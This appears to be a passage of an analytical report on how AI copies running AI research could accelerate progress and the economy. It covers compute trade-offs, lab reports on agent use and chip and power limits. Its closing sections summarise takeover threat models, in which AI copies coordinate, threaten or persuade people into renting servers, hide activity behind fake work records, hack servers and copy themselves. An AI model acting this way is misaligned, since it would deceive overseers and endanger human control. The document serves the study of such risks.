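| 50% | 7.5 million | 0.5 | 1.0 | 35 | 810 |
| 90% | 13.5 million | 0.1 | 0.2 | 21 | 1,450 |

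If researchers and experiments are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, research effort can never double, however many copies the lab runs. Effort peaks when the lab uses about 1.4% of its chips for copies, and using half of them leaves effort no higher than with no copies at all. If researchers and experiments are substitutes, effort keeps rising as the lab moves chips from experiments to copies, until nearly all of them run copies.

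These multiples overstate the gain in speed because they don't account for losses from parallel work. With λ at 0.5, using 1% of the chips to run copies would make progress about 1.4 times faster when σ is 0.5 and 4.3 times faster when σ is 2.58.

The same formula gives a test for whether a lab should run any copies. Unless σ is zero, moving the first few chips from experiments to copies raises output only if

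(1 − γ) × n > γ

where n is the number of people the whole pool of chips could match, divided by the number of researchers the lab already has. With equal weights, n has to be greater than 1. In the table it is 5,000, so a few copies are clearly worthwhile. But if an hour of expert work costs $3,000 in computing, as in Greenblatt's illustration, the whole pool matches only about 2,300 experts. The lab should then use all its chips for experiments, even if copies could easily substitute for them. Inference Magazine's advice therefore suits a period when expert-level copies are very expensive. If copies are cheap, it holds only if research needs people and experiments in nearly fixed proportions.

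Labs could also get more from each experiment. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Copies of the model working as researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, or work on improvements that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. More efficient training methods also reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

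Better algorithms don't let a lab run more useful experiments if those experiments have to be nearly as large as its biggest training run. If the lab uses a better method to train a more capable model on the same chips, the experiments needed to improve that model still take as much compute as before. The number of useful experiments then depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which better algorithms do not change.

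### What the data show about substitution

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Researchers' pay rose over this period while computing became much cheaper, so they looked at how far the companies shifted toward computing as its relative price fell. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes researchers and computing strong substitutes. When they instead measured experiments relative to the size of each company's training runs, σ came out at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the two are used in fixed proportions.

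This difference determines whether software alone can set off accelerating progress in their model. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when φ + λ is greater than 1. This is the same as r being greater than 1, where r = λ ÷ (1 − φ). For example, if φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, r is 1.2. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only when φ alone is greater than 1. Human researchers could then set off accelerating progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

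Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 suggest that it spent more on research compute than on training. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it may well have changed. The assumption most affects the estimate based on large experiments, because a fixed ratio means that the number of such experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

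Past improvements in algorithms give some support to the view that progress depends on more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pretraining about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new algorithms mostly help at larger scales, a lab with a fixed number of chips may soon run out of useful new algorithms. But the pattern may instead exist because researchers expected to have more chips every year and so looked for methods that work at large scale. Copies working with a fixed supply might look for different methods.

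*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines a different limit, the tasks that only people can do. In its model, better software can make AI research cheaper to run or reduce the share of tasks that need people. As long as some steps need people, cheaper copies help less and less because those steps hold up the rest. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it cannot show whether a shortage of that compute would stop an intelligence explosion first.

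Human staff could also concentrate on those steps. In an example from Eth and Davidson, staff put 20 times as much effort into the last 5% of research tasks. That would help little if those tasks mostly consist of waiting for experiments.

### Waiting for training runs

Even if copies produce ideas very quickly, some improvements reach the copies only after a new training run. The reference run takes 90 days. If every later model also needed 90 days, a lab training models one after another could train only four a year, however many researchers it had.

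A lab could use part of each software improvement to shorten the next run. If each run takes k times as long as the previous one, and k is less than 1, the total time for all future runs is limited:

total time = length of the first run ÷ (1 − k)

If the first run takes 90 days, any number of runs will take at most 360 days in total with a k of 0.75, or 900 days with a k of 0.9. Shorter runs use less compute, though. A lab whose methods become four times more efficient could train a model with four times the effective compute in the same time, but only three times if it also cuts the run to 75% of its length. For progress to accelerate, software has to improve fast enough to make up for the shorter runs and still leave r above 1.

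Labs can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by training it further or giving it better tools. Eth and Davidson report Davidson's estimate that retraining would make it take one to three times as long to get from fully automated research to strongly superhuman AI. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one, though they do not consider the question settled.

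*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the length of the development cycle among the quantities that outsiders could measure. It defines a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. When the number is above 1, a small improvement in one generation of AI leads to larger gains in later generations, and when it is below 1, the effect fades. A lab could cross this threshold before anyone notices progress speeding up. Progress could also be rapid for other reasons, such as more chips, while the number stays below 1.

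### What the labs report

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published their own measurements of how much of their research AI already does.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic found that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used internal messages and documents to rate its work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at this level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the work is fully autonomous. The 26% figure does not show how much faster Anthropic's research has become.

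Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents are doing research and engineering at the company at any one time. The company's chips could run far more. If each agent wrote 50 tokens per second, and the model and chips performed like those in the reference run, 30,000 agents would need about 2,900 H100s. Anthropic had the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even if each agent used ten times as much computing power, together they would use less than 3% of that capacity.

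The number of agents therefore probably doesn't limit research at Anthropic today, but people may be part of the limit. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become a new bottleneck at the company. Anthropic also imagines a future in which people still set the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or 100,000. That would multiply the workforce by 100 to 1,000, far less than Davidson's factor.

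OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as one day. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked.

OpenAI's figure measures hours of running time, not research output. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, misreads it as more than three days of research output for each human day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets it more carefully as the amount of work OpenAI gives to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

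OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. At $2 an hour, $600 would rent about 12 H100s around the clock. The median researcher's agents probably used fewer chips than that, because OpenAI's prices include a profit. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, estimated from OpenAI's chart that the median was about $50 in April and $150 in June. He guessed that the jump in late July came when employees got access to GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a better model increased agent use more than the previous months of gradual adoption did, though a higher price per token could also explain part of the rise in spending.

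OpenAI also reported that the number of experiments per researcher, counting only researchers who run experiments, reached a record in August. Agents might be helping researchers run more experiments, but OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power also grew a great deal. If experiments and researchers are complements, more chips alone would have had a similar effect.

Agents still depend on people for much of the work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents wrote. OpenAI expects that overall progress will probably be slower than the growth in its measures of agent use and code. It also expects that compute could become more of a limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

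When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, its researchers used most of the freed chips for other research, which suggests that they had more experiments to run than chips to run them on. New security rules took effect on August 7, and within a week the computing power used for Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by 59%. Increased use by other models made up about 85% of the drop.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

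Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. Cunningham and colleagues used what the companies have published to test whether progress could sustain its own acceleration with no growth in human staff or chips. In their model, the answer is yes if

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better software > 1

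The return to research plays the same role as r. They set it to 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. For capability they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks and gives a last term of about 6.5. The product is then greater than 1 only if each additional point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15%.

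To estimate the actual productivity gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, short of the 15% needed. Reaching 15% would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and a separate survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

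However, this result depends heavily on r, the return to research. If r were 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range, the threshold would fall to about 8% per point, and Anthropic's 9% would exceed it. If r were 0.5, the threshold would be about 31%. A value above roughly 1.8 would reverse the conclusion, and nobody has measured r for frontier AI research well enough to rule that out.

An average over 16 points also hides any recent increase in the gain per point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is rising. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, so the growth shows how quickly labs are adopting agents but not how much computing power the agents now use.

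Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall if AI is good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI research cuts the compute for one of them by a factor of a thousand but leaves the other unchanged. Total compute falls by almost half, and after that even a million more copies working on the improved step would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, such as making models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of models, where testing an idea can take a large training run.

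## What many copies would mean for the economy and for human control

Companies could also use their copies for work outside research. The case for very fast economic growth starts from the supply of AI chips, which has been more than doubling each year, faster than any country's workforce can grow.

### Why doubling the chips could more than double output

Epoch AI argues that output could grow faster than the number of chips. A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of its model, which doubles its output. It can also use twice as much compute to train the next model, so that each copy gets more done. People benefit from new ideas too, but a company can't add trained engineers by copying the ones it has.

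Epoch writes this as

output ∝ I × T^c

where T is training compute, I is inference compute and c describes how well one can replace the other. The formula follows from two assumptions. With the same model, twice as much inference compute gives twice the output. And if a company cuts training compute by a factor of x, it can keep output the same by using x^c times as much inference compute.

Epoch's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2 × 2^c, or four. The table shows how the result changes with the trade-offs that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated for particular techniques.

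| Trade-off | c | Output after doubling both kinds of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 0.58 | 3 times |
| Epoch's round value | 1 | 4 times |
| Repeated attempts, answers hard to check | 1.45 | 5.5 times |
| Repeated attempts, answers easy to check | 2 | 8 times |

Most of the gain comes from better copies rather than more copies. Under the Chinchilla rule, doubling both training and inference compute allows only 1.4 times as many copies, so each copy would have to do about 2.8 times as much useful work for output to quadruple. The estimates of c measure the compute needed to reach the same score on a task, and the improvement an employer sees may be smaller than the improvement in scores.

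Companies can't trade training for inference without limit, since each technique covers only a few powers of ten. Epoch shows that this need not matter if the trade works within some range of ratios between the two. Suppose the range is a factor of 100 wide, c is 1, and a company starts at the end with the most training. It can cut training compute tenfold and use ten times as much inference compute for the same output, which takes it to the other end of the range. If it then cuts inference compute a hundredfold, output falls a hundredfold and the ratio is back where it started. The company now has a tenth of each kind of compute and a hundredth of the output. In reverse, ten times as much of both gives 100 times the output. (Epoch's formula for the size of this step contains an exponent of 1 + c where its own conditions require 1 ÷ (1 + c), but the conclusion is the same.)

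The gains must eventually end, because generating an original token can't take much less than one FLOP, and on many tasks better training probably stops improving performance at some point. Epoch therefore expects increasing returns to last for only some number of doublings.

Epoch's calculation also assumes that prices stay the same however much AI produces. Suppose instead that customers buy e percent more whenever the price falls by 1%. If doubling the chips quadruples output, the price has to fall by a factor of 4^(1 ÷ e) before customers will buy all of it. If e is 2, the price halves, so doubling the chips only doubles revenue. If e is 1, revenue doesn't rise, although customers get four times as much for the same total price.

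Epoch shows where increasing returns could lead by describing an imaginary economy in which AI makes the chips it runs on. Half the chips train models, the other half run copies that make more chips, and chips never wear out. With c at 1 and both chips and training compute starting at 1, the first four doublings of the chip stock take about 1.05, 0.65, 0.43 and 0.30 units of time. The stock would become infinite after about 3.14 units. A real economy would run short of electricity, factories or materials long before that, and for now it also needs people to build the factories.

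### How fast the AI workforce could grow

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organization Forethought, estimates that the number of AI workers at a fixed level of ability could multiply by 25 each year. This is because the compute available for inference grows about 2.5 times a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. By comparison, the number of human researchers grows about 4% a year.

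The tenfold figure comes partly from prices. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to about $0.04 in under three years. But part of this fall comes from cheaper chips, which are already included in the growth in inference compute. If chips deliver 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year, removing this double counting cuts the growth rate from 25-fold to about 19-fold.

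The paper also gives a theoretical reason for running costs to fall about tenfold a year. Effective training compute, which also counts better training methods, grows about tenfold a year, and doubling it roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. This matches Epoch's trade-off with c = 1. With c = 0.58, the value for overtraining, costs would fall only 3.8-fold a year and the workforce would grow about 9.5-fold.

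Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that growth in chips alone increases the world's capacity to generate tokens with a model of fixed size by a factor of about 3.4 each year. The AI workforce can grow faster than that only if smaller models catch up with larger ones or models use fewer tokens for the same job.

caseymilkweed calculated that all the Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people at any moment, or about 24 million people on eight-hour shifts, and put the number of knowledge workers worldwide at roughly a billion. 01.me instead estimated how many AI workers customers could hire with the $90 billion a year they were spending on AI services in early 2026, and got 6.8 million. The table shows how long it would take to get from each estimate to a billion workers if the number of AI workers grew 3.4-fold or 19-fold a year.

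| Starting point | AI workers | Share of a billion | Years at 3.4-fold growth | Years at 19-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Nvidia chips, end of 2024 | 24 million | 2.4% | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Epoch's estimate for OpenAI, autumn 2025 | 7 million | 0.7% | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| All working AI chips, end of 2025, using this reference's middle case | 210 to 280 million | 21% to 28% | 1.0 to 1.3 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
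| AI services bought, early 2026 | 6.8 million | 0.7% | 4.1 | 1.7 |

The last row measures the labor that customers paid for, and the other rows measure what the chips could do. If the estimate of the starting number is ten times too high, the total reaches a billion about two years later than forecast at the slower growth rate and nine months later at the faster one. The growth rate therefore matters more than the starting number for forecasts a few years out.

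All these figures assume that a copy's working history is fairly short. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens per second Kimi K2.6 could generate on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which make up about 40% of the world's supply. K2.6 is an open model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and it scores about as well as GPT-5 did in August 2025 on Epoch's index of general ability. Epoch checked its calculation against 111 test runs on real hardware. The chips could generate about 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of a long task.

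If a model has to write 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, the chips could do the work of 216 million to 2.2 billion workers with short prompts, but only 5 million to 54 million with long ones. A billion AI workers on long tasks could still be several years away.

Electricity could also limit growth. In the middle case, a billion AI workers would need about 57 million H100s. These would use 83 gigawatts, more than 40 times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, though newer chips would need less. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a world in which AI supplies as much as half of all labor. Because the electricity needed depends on how many tokens a day's work takes, the post suggests tracking whether that number stays between the low millions and the low tens of millions. The middle case assumes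 2.5 million.

### What could hold growth back

Even an unlimited AI workforce would not raise output without limit if some work still needed people. Suppose AI does a share a of all tasks at almost no cost, and everyone moves to the rest. If tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, the most that output can grow is

maximum growth in output = (1 − a)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

If tasks have to go together in fixed proportions (σ = 0), automating half of them can at most double output, and automating 90% can at most raise it tenfold. With σ at 0.5, the limits are 4-fold and 100-fold. Actual gains would probably be smaller, because these limits assume that displaced workers move immediately to the remaining tasks, and an accountant can't immediately become a nurse. So a country could have more AI workers than human ones and still grow at an ordinary rate, if the AI could do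 only a small share of the country's work.

Physical work is the largest obvious gap in what the copies could do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person, but predicts that AI will solve most of the problem of controlling robots and that mass production will cut their cost. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and co-wrote AI 2027, described a quicker way to get physical work done in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. A very capable AI could direct unskilled workers through their phones, telling them where each part goes, while companies converted car factories to make robots. The AI would need to be far better at planning and supervision than any current model, and converting the factories would still take time.

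Compute may also become expensive as demand grows. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while supply at a fixed model size was growing 3.4-fold. It based this on several rough indicators, including the tokens Google reports processing. If every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, those engineers alone would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. With long prompts, the chips in Epoch's calculation could not meet the upper end of that range.

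Epoch expects the price of large models to rise as a result, while everyday users move to smaller ones. It estimates that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 if an engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 can do it, so the price could rise 5-fold to 100-fold before people become cheaper. Scarcity would leave the number of AI workers the same but give more of the gains to the owners of chips and models. High profits would encourage companies to build more data centers, though these take time to finish.

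Each additional worker is also likely to add less than the one before. If labor has a weight of 0.7 in production and the stock of buildings and machines stays the same, ten times as much labor raises output only fivefold, and the value of an extra hour of work falls by half. Putting the copies to work would also be harder than making them. A manager who received a million new colleagues would need to assign their work and keep them from duplicating each other's efforts. A new drug would still need trials, regulatory approval and a factory before anyone could buy it.

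Forethought's paper accepts that adding researchers brings diminishing returns, but argues that the AI workforce could grow fast enough to outweigh them. It estimates that achieving a century's worth of technological progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort, or 10,000 times after a generous allowance for slow experiments. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort matches that of human researchers and then grows fivefold a year for ten years, a total increase of about 10 million-fold. This leaves a large margin for error, but the conclusion depends on AI that can do nearly all the thinking that research requires. Epoch AI considers 7 million digital workers far too few to cause explosive growth across the economy, even if they could do any job.

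### Whether large numbers could defeat humanity

In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky asks whether several hundred million AI copies, none smarter than a person, could defeat humanity if they worked together. He leaves open whether AI systems would ever want to. Earlier arguments had mostly imagined a superintelligent AI that could hack any computer, manipulate anyone or invent new weapons.

He compares the copies to a large and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who attack humanity using only the internet. The copies would outnumber the employees of Google or Intel by more than a thousand to one and equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more chips and improve their own software until they numbered in the billions.

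The argument assumes that the copies share a goal and act on it together. Copies with the same weights would probably understand each other well, and Karnofsky notes that they could communicate by something as simple as email. But similar minds don't always cooperate, and the copies would work for different customers. A company might also train some of them further for particular jobs, which would make them less alike.

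Amodei thinks a "country of geniuses" could probably take over the world if it chose to. It would do as much thinking as 500 million people, so its strength would come from numbers and speed as well as ability. He disputes that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power, because he thinks models pick up many humanlike personalities from training and don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. He still considers coherent, destructive behavior a real risk, because training is unpredictable and tests may miss a fault.

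People could try to shut the copies down. Karnofsky considers this a serious obstacle if most copies ran in a few places, so he argues that the copies would first need a safe "headquarters." They might persuade or threaten people into renting servers for them, or hide their activity on a company's computers behind convincing records of normal work.

The size of the population affects which of these would work. In the middle case, 300 million AI workers would need about 17 million H100s and 25 gigawatts, more than all the AI chips working at the end of 2025. Karnofsky suggests that a huge population could live in a relatively small space, perhaps underground, but with anything like current hardware it could hide only what it was doing, not its power supply. A group equal to 10,000 workers would need fewer than 600 chips, which a front company could rent for about $10 million a year.

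Copies also need a way to act in the physical world. Karnofsky and Amodei both say the copies could control existing machines and hire people who never meet them. This is plausible for running a business or breaking into computer systems, but building an army would take factories, materials and many months in which people could notice.

Another objection is that rival companies and governments would have AI of their own. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if all the AI systems side together against people. That assumes much more than cooperation between copies of one model. OpenAI's whole fleet was only about 11% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so copies of its model would have been outnumbered unless other companies' models joined them.

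Karnofsky also expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He points out that in civil wars and revolutions, people can go quickly from peace to fighting once they see a chance to win together. If AIs could do the same, a long quiet period would be weak evidence of safety.

The several hundred million copies may be hard to use, and his conclusion may not need them. Human institutions have never absorbed that many workers in a year, and the first developer might have only six months to two years before a rival caught up. In that time, a government would probably care more about drones, surveillance and access to raw materials than about a vast research staff.

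It might also build sites for its AI with their own power supply and protection from attack, to keep rivals from stealing or destroying it. Such a site could serve as the headquarters that Karnofsky describes, and the copies would not have to deceive anyone to get it. A much smaller number of copies could then be dangerous if they had access to weapons or vital computer systems.

In Karnofsky's example of a world with few human-level AIs, one of them hacks into some servers, makes a few copies of itself, recruits human allies and rents more computing power with the money it earns. The important numbers in that scenario are how many chips an AI could obtain without being noticed and how fast the number of its copies could grow.

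### What changes at 7 million or 400,000

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a lower bound of 400,000, makes it possible to repeat Karnofsky's comparison for 2025 hardware. The table uses his figure of 5 billion working-age people, Epoch's figure of 2.1 million staff at the world's largest employer, and the middle case for chips and power.

| AI workers | Share of working-age people | Compared with the largest employer | H100s needed | Power |
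|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 6% | 143 times as many | 17 million | 25 GW |
| 7 million | 0.14% | 3.3 times as many | 400,000 | 580 MW |
| 400,000 | 0.008% | about a fifth as many | 23,000 | 33 MW |

An AI population of 7 million workers would be too small to rival humanity in numbers, so a takeover would depend on superior ability, human allies or control of critical systems. It could still outnumber the experts in a particular field. Epoch estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people combined, so even 400,000 digital workers would outnumber them 40 to one. With a similar advantage in computer security, AI attackers could overwhelm human defenders, provided the attackers were capable of the work and the defenders didn't have AI of their own.

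A smaller starting population also gives people more time. Growing from 7 million to 300 million copies takes about three years at 3.4-fold annual growth and 15 months at 19-fold growth. Starting from 400,000, it takes about five and a half years at the slower rate and a little over two at the faster one. During most of that time, people would still decide how many chips to build and which models to run on them. They could use the delay to look for faults in the models, but this would help only if they were willing to stop using a profitable system.

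### Many copies of a few models

A million copies of one model would largely share the same values and loyalties, unlike a million human workers. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in September 2025 that he expects one to five companies to lead, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest models. That gives between one and 15 models, which he rounds to "10 minds." If these models were superintelligent and controlled robots, weapons and what people read on their phones, their values would determine almost everything.

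He expects this concentration because large training runs and data centers have large returns to scale. Epoch's formula implies the same. With c at 1, two companies with half the chips each produce a quarter as much as one company with all of them, so together they produce half as much. Real companies have other reasons to stay separate, and a customer may prefer to have more than one supplier.

Even if there were only ten models, the copies of each would not necessarily all behave alike. Amodei expects groups of copies to be trained differently for different jobs, customers give models different instructions, and models already behave differently in different circumstances. But a value or fault that remained despite these differences would appear in every group, and the people affected would have few other models to use.

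The copies could threaten human control even if they never rebelled. Kokotajlo says that if developers learned to give a model exactly the values they chose, a chief executive or a small group could end up choosing for everyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about governments. A dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides, but an army of loyal AI systems would remove that check. A regime could also copy its AI's values unchanged for generations.

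This would take fewer copies than Karnofsky's argument requires. A few hundred thousand could handle a government's most important decisions, and the model's values would matter more with each additional office that relied on it. Forethought's paper recommends spreading data centers and access to frontier models among democratic countries. Kokotajlo thinks a world of billions of small, independent systems is unlikely, so he proposes letting people vote on the values of the few models that remain. That would work only if developers could reliably give a model the values people chose, which he says nobody yet knows how to do.
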